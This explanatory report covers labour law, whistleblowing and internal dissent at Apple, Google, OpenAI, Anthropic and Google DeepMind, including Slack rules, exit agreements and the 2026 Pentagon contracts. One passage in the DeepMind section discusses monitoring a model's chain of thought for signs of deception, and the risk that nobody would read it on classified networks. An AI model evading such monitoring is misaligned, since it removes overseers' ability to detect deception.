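The right to discuss pay doesn't necessarily include a right to do so on the company's Slack. In *Purple Communications* (2014), the labour board decided that employees who used company email for work could presumptively use it for protected discussions in their own time. It overturned that decision in *Caesars Entertainment* (2019). According to the NLRB's *Board Restores Employers’ Right to Restrict Use of Email*, employers may now restrict the use of their email and other IT systems, provided they don't discriminate against protected communications. The decision makes an exception where company email is the only reasonable way for employees to reach each other during non-working time in the workday. A fully remote team might try to rely on this exception.

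The ban on discrimination matters more at a technology company. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, warns that a company which lets staff discuss birthday parties and sport on its messaging system can't single out protected talk for restriction. Google had mailing lists about cats, so it would have had trouble defending a ban on discussing salaries by arguing that its forums were only for work.

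SHRM explains that under *Stericycle* (2023), a company rule can be illegal if employees could reasonably read it as discouraging them from using their labour rights, even if it never mentions those rights. SHRM gives the example of a broad rule against negative comments about the company. The employer can defend such a rule by showing that it serves an important business need and that no narrower wording would meet that need.

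By that test, Meta's rule against "insulting, criticizing, or antagonizing" colleagues or board members looks vulnerable, because employees can hardly complain about how a manager treats staff without criticizing the manager. A ban on insults alone would be narrower. Meta's ban on discussing abortion might also discourage employees from asking about their benefits, such as whether the company's health plan covers abortion. No ruling has applied the test to either rule, and *Stericycle* would not protect a post that was only about a model.

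*Caesars* seemed secure in late 2026, but *Stericycle* did not. In an August memorandum, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, the labour board's general counsel, who runs its prosecutions, listed the precedents she wants to change (Carey, 2026). She asks for *Stericycle* to be reversed in a case against Honeywell, and does not list *Caesars*. She also intends to have the board revisit *Miller Plastic Products* (2023), a decision on what counts as concerted activity.

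By tradition, the labour board overturns a precedent only with three votes, and the Republicans gained their third member in August. The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026), published on 19 November, treats the targeted precedents as binding until the board replaces them. Carey has told regional offices to keep applying them. But she can decline to prosecute a case, and nobody can review that decision, so an employee with a good claim under *Stericycle* may never get a hearing.

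The new majority changed the treatment of abusive language in September 2026, when it decided in *Lion Elastomers* that a company can discipline someone for abuse during protected activity if it proves that it acted because of the abuse. Mondaq's *Workplace Civility* says that employers felt the older standards made them tolerate racist or sexually harassing speech in such settings. The change seems reasonable for a moderated forum, since colleagues shouldn't have to put up with slurs in a thread about pay. But a company may look for one rude sentence in a complaint it wants to punish for other reasons.

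### Apple and the pay-equity channel

In 2021, Apple employees were using Slack to criticize the company and press for changes at work. Ashley Gjøvik, a senior engineering program manager, posted criticisms there, Janneke Parrish pushed for workplace changes, and Cher Scarlett, an engineer, tried to circulate a wage survey.

Apple refused to let employees create a channel called #community-pay-equity, though The Verge reported at the time that the company allowed a channel about dogs. Under *Caesars*, Apple could have limited Slack to work use, but such a limit is hard to reconcile with allowing the dog channel.

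According to an accusation reported by AppleInsider, Apple's Slack rules stopped workers from creating new channels, and Apple told them to take workplace concerns to a manager or a "People Support" channel. This replaces an open forum with something closer to a formal escalation route. That may suit an employee who wants to keep a complaint about her boss private, but it works badly for pay, because an employee can't tell that she is underpaid until she knows what others earn.

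Gjøvik, Parrish and others went to the labour board in late 2021, and the agency's prosecutors issued the main complaints about Slack three years later. These complaints are accusations, and a judge still has to hear each case. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Accused of Firing Worker Over Labor Advocacy on Slack* (2024) covers the first complaint, announced on 11 October 2024. The complaint accused Apple of keeping illegal rules about Slack, firing an employee who had used it to push for changes, and questioning workers about their social media activity.

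A second complaint followed at the end of the month. Hussain (2024) reports that it concerned the refused channel, overly broad confidentiality rules and pressure on the engineer with the wage survey to quit. Apple had also told workers that they couldn't discuss the financial incentives it used to reach sales goals, saying these were confidential. Apple said it strongly disagreed with the claims about its Slack rules.

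In April 2025 Apple settled Gjøvik's charge about its policies and agreed to revise rules that had limited employees' discussion of working conditions, according to HR Grapevine's *Apple lawsuit prompts nationwide labor rights reset on confidentiality* (2025). That September, after a change of administration in Washington, prosecutors withdrew many of the other allegations. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that these included Parrish's dismissal, the confidentiality rules and the claim that Apple had made workers think it was watching them. The regional director wrote that the agency had reconsidered the allegations after careful investigation.

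Part of that case survived. The NLRB docket page *Apple, Inc* shows an amended complaint dated the same day as the dismissal letter, and the case was still open in February 2026. A correction to Engadget's *US labor board drops allegation that Apple's CEO violated employees' rights* (2025) shows that Scarlett's charges were also still pending in September 2025. A separate NLRB docket page, *Apple Inc*, which appears to be for her case, records a dismissal letter in December 2025 but still lists the case as open.

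None of these steps, including the prosecutors' complaint and their later retreat, decided whether Apple could lawfully refuse the pay channel. The settlement did give employees better rules, but it came three and a half years after Gjøvik filed her charge. Enforcement this slow can improve the conditions for later posts, but it can't keep a thread open while employees still need it.

The labour board did rule for Apple in another dispute about Slack. Ellen Shen, a software developer, sent mass emails and Slack messages about what the board considered her personal issues with management, and Apple dismissed her for disruptive behaviour. In May 2026 the board upheld a judge's finding that Section 7 didn't protect the messages, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer's Labor Law Charges* (2026). Under this ruling, sending a personal complaint to many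 people doesn't make it group action.

### What Google had to tell its staff

Google's September 2019 settlement began with Kevin Cernekee, the Republican engineer who complained of bullying on the company's internal forums. He filed a complaint with the labour board in 2015, while still working at Google. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette also mentions complaints from other employees, who said that Google had stifled dissent.

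Google agreed to withdraw its discipline of Cernekee and to let workers discuss job issues with colleagues or the press, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Workers Free to Talk Pay, Diversity Under NLRB Settlement* (2019). Rappler reported that Google also had to post a notice of employees' rights on its internal network and on paper at its headquarters. Those rights include discussing working conditions with each other and pushing for changes such as pay raises and safety improvements (Star Tribune, *Google settles with labor board over employee speech*, 2019).

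The settlement came three weeks after Google's new community guidelines, which already allowed staff to discuss pay and working conditions. The notice therefore probably helped most by showing nervous employees that they could rely on federal law as well as the company's goodwill. It gave them no new right to debate products or customers.

The dismissals that November led the agency's prosecutors to accuse Google, in December 2020, of illegally spying on employees and firing them for activism. Their case eventually covered five dismissed workers. One of them, Laurence Berland, reached a private settlement that the labour board approved in July 2021, according to Eidelson (2021). Google denied wrongdoing, and the agency was still pursuing other allegations in September 2021. The settlement's terms are secret, so Berland's colleagues couldn't learn from his case whether it was safe to search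 the intranet for a controversial contract.

### Whistleblower law and the forum post

Ines would do better under a law that protects warnings about danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but the United States appears to have had no federal whistleblower law specific to AI in force by late 2026.

California's section 1107.1, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Open forums are good at reaching engineers on other teams, but the law may not protect those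 engineers if they notice and report such a danger.

Section 1107.1 also lists who may receive the warning: the state attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague covered by the same law who can investigate or correct the problem. A post on an open forum may reach a suitable manager along with two thousand other people. The section doesn't mention forums, so the company could argue that it punished the employee for telling the others. Ines would be safer sending her concern directly to the manager before posting it.

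British law protects disclosures on a wider range of subjects. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker makes a qualifying disclosure by giving information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger can be to the public, and she can act alone. Disclosures to the employer are the easiest to protect, while disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions. The Act doesn't specify whether a post to the whole staff counts as a disclosure to the employer. A tribunal might well accept a post on a forum that managers regularly read, but an email to a manager avoids the uncertainty.

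She also has to disclose information. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal required a disclosure to contain enough facts to point towards the danger or breach. "Who is responsible for monitoring?" probably fails that test. A statement that the monitor checks one action in twenty and nobody reads the alerts before Monday might pass. Those details are better kept off an open forum, so Ines could post the general question there and send the facts to her manager.

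Section 43J of the same Act voids any agreement between worker and employer in so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. This would limit a contract clause such as Google DeepMind's ban on criticism, but the rest of the clause would stand. An employee who reported facts about a dangerous test to her manager could rely on section 43J, but one who only called a military contract immoral could not.

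## What OpenAI and Anthropic claim about open Slack and shared documents

OpenAI and Anthropic staff do much of their arguing on Slack, according to people who work or have worked there. Outsiders have had little chance to check how well this works. AIWI compares the reporting policies that AI companies publish, but a policy doesn't show who answers when an employee posts a concern. Most of the evidence therefore comes from executives, current and former employees, and a few leaked messages.

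### A former employee's account of OpenAI

The engineer Calvin French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025), he writes that everything ran on Slack and that he received about ten emails in his time there. Executives, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, regularly joined in. Researchers often started projects without asking permission, and teams formed around the promising ones. French-Owen thought the best ideas tended to win.

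The company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year. By the end French-Owen had been there longer than about 70 percent of his colleagues. Slack should help so many newcomers, because they can look up old arguments and see who knows what, as Leonardi found at the credit card company. But OpenAI had three or four prototypes of Codex, its coding agent, before it decided to launch one, and French-Owen saw half a dozen pieces of code that did much the same job. He attributes this duplication to the freedom that teams had. The duplication also suggests that people on a shared Slack can miss or ignore what other teams are doing. If so, Ines and the colleague whose test had the same gap in monitoring could both work at OpenAI for months without finding each other.

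He also writes that researchers mostly worked on problems that interested them, and that work they considered boring or solved probably wouldn't get done. Arranging for someone to read alerts on a Saturday is boring work, so a forum where good ideas attract volunteers may help a new research proposal much more than a complaint about a duty roster.

OpenAI was also "a very secretive place", which French-Owen blames on outside scrutiny. It had a handful of Slack workspaces (separate areas with their own members) with different permissions, and it guarded its revenue and spending more closely than other information. He doesn't say whether these restrictions kept safety researchers from information they needed.

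French-Owen left on good terms and thought he might return. He worked on products but saw many people working on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and help with biological weapons. His description of Slack is probably reliable, since he had little reason to invent it. His belief that the best ideas win is weaker evidence, because he helped launch Codex, one of the ideas that won. Even with Slack available, some employees who worried about model testing in 2026 wrote to executives privately.

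### OpenAI's exit agreements

French-Owen regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it internally. Many employees also seem to have learned about its exit agreements from the press.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which Piper estimated was likely worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024).

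This secrecy helps explain why the news didn't spread on Slack. The employees who received the agreement were leaving or had left, and those who signed it couldn't warn the colleagues who stayed. The terms became public after Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, refused to sign.

The agreement also removed the benefit a company can get when employees explain why they resigned. Some of the Google employees who quit over Project Maven wrote down their reasons, and colleagues collected them. An OpenAI employee who did the same after signing would have put her shares at risk.

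Some executives knew about the problem before the press did. In a leaked internal message, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He added that "the fact that it went this long before the catch is on me", according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*. By the company's own account, executives could have told staff about a month sooner. Vox later published exit papers from 29 April that still contained such terms, so OpenAI seems to have kept using them after Kwon's team noticed.

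Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that employees raised concerns after the first Vox report, and that some objected particularly to the link with their shares. On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had never cancelled any vested equity and never would. It released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, but not those it had also promised not to criticize. It also promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers and told current staff about the change.

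Internal discussion did not reveal the terms, but it probably helped speed up the reversal, because every employee would one day face the same papers and OpenAI needed them to stay. Public embarrassment alone might have been enough, though, and Kwon said the company had already been working on a fix. Bloomberg doesn't say whether employees complained on Slack, at a meeting or in private, so the forum's contribution is unknown.

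Few safety doubts would unite staff so easily, because the exit agreements threatened employees' own money.

After the reversal, former employees still had a reason to be careful about criticizing the company. OpenAI's shares didn't trade on a stock exchange, and the company controlled the occasional sales in which employees could cash them out. A critic who kept her shares could still worry that she wouldn't be able to sell them.

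### Notebooks and long memos at Anthropic

The most detailed claims about openness at Anthropic come from its leaders. Chief executive Dario Amodei gives a company-wide talk every two weeks, known as the "Dario Vision Quest". He told Fortune that he brings a three- or four-page document and speaks for an hour on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. He says that a large fraction of the company attends and that he answers questions plainly, without "corpo speak". He also answers employees' questions in his own Slack channel.

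In April 2026 Anthropic's head of growth described the company's Slack system on a podcast. Every employee has a personal channel called a "notebook", open to colleagues, where they write about what they are thinking and working on. He said he encourages people to "argue with Dario", according to Digital Today. The Mainstream's *Anthropic promotes open dissent culture, encourages employees to challenge CEO publicly* quotes him saying that employees can also join the notebooks of people in research and other areas and learn whatever they want.

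A notebook might be a better place for an unfinished doubt than a companywide channel. Ines could write "Does anyone know who reads the alerts on Saturday?" among her other notes without seeming to accuse the manager in front of everyone. The few colleagues who follow her notebook are also more likely than a random employee to know something about monitoring. But if 2,000 people each wrote 100 words a day, they would produce 200,000 words daily, about the length of two novels. Most notes would have only a few readers, and the person with the answer might not be one of them.

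Founded's admiring article *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly* also reports employees saying that Amodei explains changes of strategy in long Slack posts. The posts invite equally long replies, which leave a running archive of the company's debates. The archive could help later employees see why the company made a decision, but the length of the exchanges could discourage someone who has only a few sentences to contribute, especially if she already believes she needs solid data before speaking up.

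An Anthropic employee said in a public online discussion that if he thought the company was breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, he would post about it in the most suitable Slack channel, usually one open to all staff. For compartmentalized work, he might use a private channel, or message the team's leader if he didn't have access to it. He said colleagues occasionally posted mild questions about whether the company was following the policy, and he was very confident that it would welcome more serious ones.

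The mild questions are evidence that people use Slack to check safety rules. His confidence about serious reports is a prediction. An employee who accuses an executive of breaking the policy might get a very different response from one who is checking a rule.

The same employee tested Anthropic's formal escalation route, an anonymous reporting platform run by an outside company. Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, or to the board if the employee didn't trust that officer. He couldn't remember the name of the internal link and had to search for it, then added easier names so others could find it. The problem was small, but a frightened or hurried employee might give up.

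### The message about Gulf money

Leaks have let outsiders check some of what Anthropic's leaders claim. On 20 July 2025, Amodei told staff on Slack that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. It was approaching the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that he wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more in capital, and that without access to it, staying among the leading AI companies would be substantially harder.

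The decision was awkward because Anthropic had previously opposed taking money from authoritarian governments, as Kurko (2025) notes in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. Amodei admitted that the decision would enrich "dictators". Futurism's highly critical *So Much for Ethical AI* quotes him as writing, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it". He argued that a business could hardly run on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

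This supports the claim that Amodei speaks plainly to his staff, since few companies would want to announce an investment by saying it would enrich dictators. Employees learned his reasons as well as his conclusion, so someone who disagreed could have challenged a specific step, for example by asking how much of the $100 billion Anthropic needed or what influence the investors would get in return.

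It isn't publicly known whether anyone did. The leaked passages don't include employees' replies or show whether Amodei would have changed the plan in response. Employees can take an honest explanation of a decision as an invitation to argue or as a sign that the argument is over. Someone would have to read the replies and compare the plan before and after them to find out which happened here.

### The memo about OpenAI and the Pentagon

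The second leak came during Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic didn't want the military to use its models for domestic surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

The same day, Amodei sent his employees a memo, apparently over the company's Slack (Fortune, 2026). It was 1,600 words long and went to more than 2,000 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He called OpenAI's deal mostly "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He also accused the Trump administration of punishing Anthropic for a lack of political loyalty.

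The Information, which broke the story the following Wednesday, contrasted the memo with the restraint Amodei had shown in public, even after a Pentagon official called him a liar. Employees evidently heard Amodei speak more frankly than the public did. The leak came at a bad time for Anthropic, because Amodei was making a last attempt to negotiate with the Pentagon and investors wanted him to calm things down.

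On Thursday Amodei apologized for the memo's tone. According to Fortune (2026), he said he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". The critics included people who had broadly sympathized with Anthropic. Some pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits on military use.

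So Amodei had been candid but, by his own later account, not careful. An employee who read the memo on Friday may have spent several days believing things about OpenAI that Amodei would soon back away from. A colleague with friends at OpenAI could have corrected those beliefs over the weekend by mentioning the open letters. If anyone did, it apparently wasn't enough to prompt a public apology. Amodei apologized six days after the memo and one day after it leaked, which suggests that publicity was the main cause.

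Neither leak shows that employees stayed silent. A chief executive's attack on a rival is more newsworthy than an engineer's reply, and leaking the reply might expose the engineer. Staff could therefore have disagreed with Amodei at length on Slack without outsiders hearing of it. It is equally possible that most employees agreed with him, or decided that a Friday night during a crisis was a bad time to object.

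Google started restricting access to its meetings and documents a few months after reporters began hearing what was said at TGIF in 2018. Anthropic had a similar reason to write less or close some channels after March 2026. A month later, its head of growth still described the notebooks as open, which suggests that it had not closed access generally by then. But executives could have become more cautious without changing anyone's access.

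### What a stolen account could reveal

Outsiders can also access internal messages without an employee's help. In 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum for OpenAI employees. Fortune (2024) describes the target as OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The company told its staff but not the public, and some employees worried that a foreign government could do the same, according to GZERO Media. Staff used the information to push for better security. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024, more than six months after staff learned of it.

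In July 2026 three researchers from the security company Hacktron used AI models made by Anthropic to exploit a flaw in third-party software that runs OpenAI's community forum, where customers discuss its products. This gave them access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees. They say they could also have reached apps connected to these accounts, such as email and Slack, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The attack took less than three days. One of the researchers, Mohan Pedhapati, estimated that it would have taken him two or three months without AI.

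OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had narrowed the permissions involved and cancelled the affected sessions. That confirms there was a flaw to fix, but OpenAI didn't say in its statement how much internal communication an attacker could have read. Hacktron wanted a reward and access to one of OpenAI's more capable models, so it had some reason to stress how serious the flaw was. Even so, employees had connected internal email to accounts that outsiders entered.

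An intruder with one employee's account can generally read what that employee can read. So the openness that lets colleagues find Ines's question also lets an intruder find it. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and can arrange its Slack in three ways:

| Arrangement | What one stolen account exposes | Who can see Ines's question |
|---|---|---|
| One workspace for everybody | Every open channel | 3,000 people |
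| Ten separate workspaces of equal size | About a tenth of the messages | 300 people |
| Ten workspaces and one shared channel for safety questions | About a tenth of the messages, plus the questions | 3,000 people, though the technical details stay with the team |

The third arrangement seems best for most doubts, because the colleague with the same gap can still find Ines's question. An intruder would learn that somebody doubts the monitoring, which would help them, but much less than the test plan would.

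It doesn't fully solve the problem for safety staff, because their work often crosses team boundaries. To check whether Ines is right, a researcher may need the test plan, the design of the monitor and a report on last month's test. If these are in three workspaces, she needs three permissions before she knows whether there is anything to worry about. A manager may also learn from her request that she is looking into his project.

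In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Since then, researchers who aren't sure which details they may take from one workspace to another have had more reason not to pursue a doubt.

A company could give its safety staff wider access than other employees have, but their accounts would then be the most valuable ones to steal. It could reduce this risk by granting access for one investigation at a time, recording which files the researcher opens, and ending the access when she finishes. For a test that starts on Friday, someone would have to approve her request within hours.

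## Google DeepMind in 2026: the Pentagon agreement and the ban on criticism

Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds the Gemini models, had two public disputes with its researchers in 2026. In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, although hundreds of employees had asked it to refuse. In October, some London staff found that their contracts forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Google kept the Pentagon agreement but began to back down on the contracts nine days after the press reported the ban.

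DeepMind's staff could appeal to older promises than other Google employees could. According to Transformer, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that the terms of the company's 2014 sale to Google ruled out military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped its own promise not to build weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

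### Two months of appeals

Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon agreement. He resigned in June and published an account of his campaign in July. The account gives only his side and leaves out most of what executives told him in private.

In late February the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models, and the press reported that Google was close to accepting such terms. On 26 February Turner posted in a DeepMind channel for current events. He called on Google to stand with Anthropic and asked colleagues how they could make the company uphold its AI principles. The post received more than 125 heart reactions.

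Turner understood that Google frowned on organizing in its large channels, so he noted who had shown support by clicking the heart and privately asked them to sign a petition. A manager could have identified the supporters the same way. The petition asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose any military deal that allowed domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Turner says about 250 people signed within a day or two, while Transformer puts the number at over 100, which may be an earlier count.

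Turner chose Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project, because he thought Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could ignore a hundred engineers quitting but not Dean's departure. After Project Maven, Pichai had claimed to have listened to the people who actually build AI. Dean had also signed the 2018 weapons pledge.

On 9 March Dean signed a brief in which AI professionals supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. People familiar with the talks told the *New York Times* that the signatures of Google researchers worried some officials, who remembered Maven and feared that Google would back out again. Employees may therefore have slowed the agreement by making Google look like an unreliable supplier, without changing their executives' minds.

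Meanwhile, Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal. It included contract language against targeting without human control and against untargeted profiling. It also proposed a seven-seat review body, with two seats for Google's cloud division, to advise Dean and Pichai on military contracts. The body could delay a deal for at most ten days. Executives could overrule it, but all of Google's AI staff would learn of it from a yearly report.

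Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead this body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't answer until Turner reminded them. One then referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited but said he wouldn't hear back for months. Turner asked the senior pair to give Hassabis a verdict either way, but says he got no reply.

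Few employees get a specific proposal to the head of their company, but Turner did so by sending a message. The proposal then ran into difficulty because nobody had to decide on it by a particular date. A formal escalation route with a deadline might at least have produced a refusal with reasons. Google says it has dedicated channels for concerns, but Turner doesn't describe sending his proposal through one.

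Senior managers also kept telling him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would never sign such a deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would sign, citing the company's government business and its legal exposure. As far as he could tell, he persuaded none of the managers. They may have believed what they said, but their assurances probably weakened the campaign, since an employee has little reason to risk her career over a deal that her boss says won't happen.

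### An agreement that staff read about in the news

On Monday 27 April more than 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, sent Pichai a letter asking him to keep Google's AI out of classified military work, Common Dreams reports. Turner signed it although he thought a ban on all classified work went too far. Google signed the agreement the same day, hours after the letter became public, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. A letter sent that late could hardly have influenced the terms.

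Google didn't tell its staff about the Pentagon agreement, and they found out from news stories shared in group chats. Turner learned of it at 11:45 that night. The nearest thing to an announcement was a note by Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, in the middle of that day's internal newsletter. Transformer reports that the note supported an emerging "consensus" on lawful use of AI but didn't mention a deal. In 2018, by contrast, executives had defended Maven in front of employees.

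The contract states that Google's models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that "should not" doesn't bind the Pentagon. The contract also gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and it reportedly requires Google to adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

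Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a spokeswoman as adding that the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to Turner, Hassabis argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail, and that its principles hadn't changed. Turner accepted that Google might work with the military, but thought it could support some uses and refuse others. On his last day, he pointed out in a discussion channel that Hassabis himself had removed the old prohibitions. Many colleagues expressed disappointment, but the contract didn't change.

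Google's review of military work seems to stop some projects, since the company reportedly gave up a bid for a drone contract after an ethics review. Turner counts this in Google's favour, but he objects that reviewers can't weigh benefits against harms when the Pentagon doesn't have to say what it is using the model for.

Some of the doubts were technical ones that a supporter of military AI could share. Safety researchers can look for signs of deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task. Turner expected the Pentagon to run Gemini on networks cut off from Google, where nobody with the right training would read that text. Ines has a similar worry about her weekend test. Managers told staff that the Pentagon would get only API access, so its software would send requests to the model. Turner guessed that the model would run on servers inside the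 classified network, in which case Google still couldn't see the requests. Some details may be secret, but Google could perhaps have said whether anyone would check the model's reasoning.

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words." Hassabis believed that a trusted person involved in decisions protects better than a formal board. In his essay *Trust is not Governance*, Kirsch concluded, like Turner, that Hassabis's presence had achieved too little. Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, but employees had no way to check.

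Some people left Google over the agreement. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, resigned and wrote that management had "lost its moral compass", TechRadar reports. In August Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Dean left Google at about the same time. No public evidence links either change to the Pentagon agreement.

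### A contract that forbade criticism for life

Kirsch had signed a confidentiality agreement in 2024 that he says "forbids any criticism forever" and has no exception for the disclosures that British law protects. He raised this in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026. He said that nothing changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. He resigned in early October over Google's military work.

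Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, used machine learning to route power through electricity grids. She helped organize a demonstration outside DeepMind's office in February. After the Pentagon agreement, she used sick leave and vacation to stop working for a time. HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she came to think petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike. Her last day was 20 October.

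The next day the BBC published an interview in which Liguori said she was "not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life". Kirsch posted the text of his clause on X the same day. Current staff in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same ban. Dozens of employees discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", a reference to Orwell's novel.

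On 30 October a Google executive replied to them internally that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" changed its terms for new hires, whose contracts no longer forbid criticism after they leave.

Existing contracts still contain the ban. New hires are also bound by it while they work at Google, since the company removed only the part that applies after they leave. Current staff want Google to remove the clause from their contracts too, according to NDTV. They could rely on a written change in court if a later executive took a different view of the October promise.

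On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google was looking to amend the existing contracts as well. She writes for a newsletter sympathetic to the union campaign and quotes no confirmation from Google, so the change may not happen.

Section 43J, the British rule on protected disclosures, may make part of the ban unenforceable. One employee thought that, if so, the ban was meant to intimidate people. A company can have a better reason for such a clause, since colleagues may argue more frankly if they don't expect a former employee to describe the argument in an interview. But confidentiality terms can protect internal discussions without forbidding a researcher to say that she disapproves of a publicly known military contract.

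The clause also weakened internal objections. An executive has more reason to answer a researcher who could later explain her resignation to the public. If the contract stops her from doing so, he can ignore her at less risk.

Google said that employees had dedicated channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies protected them against retaliation. But Liguori told the BBC, "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Another London engineer has brought a legal claim over losing his job after he emailed and leafleted colleagues about Google's work for Israel. He says he was acting as a whistleblower. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Google concluded that he had resigned, which he denies, and DeepMind disputes his account.

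### Why Google gave way on only one

Google had little to lose by not enforcing the ban, since suing a former researcher for talking about weapons would probably have hurt the company more than anything she said. It appeared to have much more to lose by refusing the Pentagon. When Anthropic refused in February, the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, Fortune reports. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal by Google alone would have sent the work to a competitor.

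Google could also change its employment contracts on its own, but it needed the Pentagon's consent to change the military agreement, and the Pentagon wanted all its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal. He thinks Google should then have turned down the agreement, which might have encouraged other companies to resist. That is possible, but turning down the agreement would have been much harder for an executive than leaving an embarrassing clause unenforced.

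Opponents of the Pentagon agreement had no draft of the contract and didn't know when Google would sign it. By the time they learned the terms, Google would have had to break a contract instead of declining one. The clause, however, was in documents that employees already had. Anyone could check Liguori's claim in a few minutes, so staff didn't spend weeks arguing about whether it was true.

Press attention alone can't explain the difference. Reporters covered the Pentagon talks for months, including the petition to Dean, and Google signed anyway. But publicity did come before the discussion of the clause. Employees checked their contracts because of the BBC interview, and the executive who answered them knew the public had already seen the wording. Kirsch's formal disclosure the month before had produced no visible result, although a few weeks is a short time to rewrite employment contracts.

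The internal discussion may still have helped by showing that the clause troubled current researchers, whom Google wanted to keep. It also gave the executive a place to answer them. There is no way to tell whether he would have made the same promise without the discussion. Google didn't say in its statement when it changed the terms for new hires, so it could have made that decision before the interview.

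### The attempt to form a union

Some DeepMind staff had already decided they needed a body that Google would have to negotiate with. In May the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognize them as representatives of about 1,000 staff tied to the London office. The unions gave Google ten working days to agree or accept mediated talks, according to Fortune (2026). Their demands included restoring the old promise on weapons and surveillance.

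Google did not recognize the unions voluntarily. Meetings followed, but on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that resolves disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A union official complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a box-ticking exercise. Bot Mutiny reports that DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. The unions' membership figures are not public, so it is hard to say how many of the 1,000 want the unions.

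By 1 December, staff expected a vote soon. The organizers want a right to refuse, for ethical reasons, to work on certain projects, such as technology that lets militaries automate killing. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal position is that a union could bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts employees work on. If that is correct, winning the vote wouldn't by itself give staff a say in the next Pentagon agreement.

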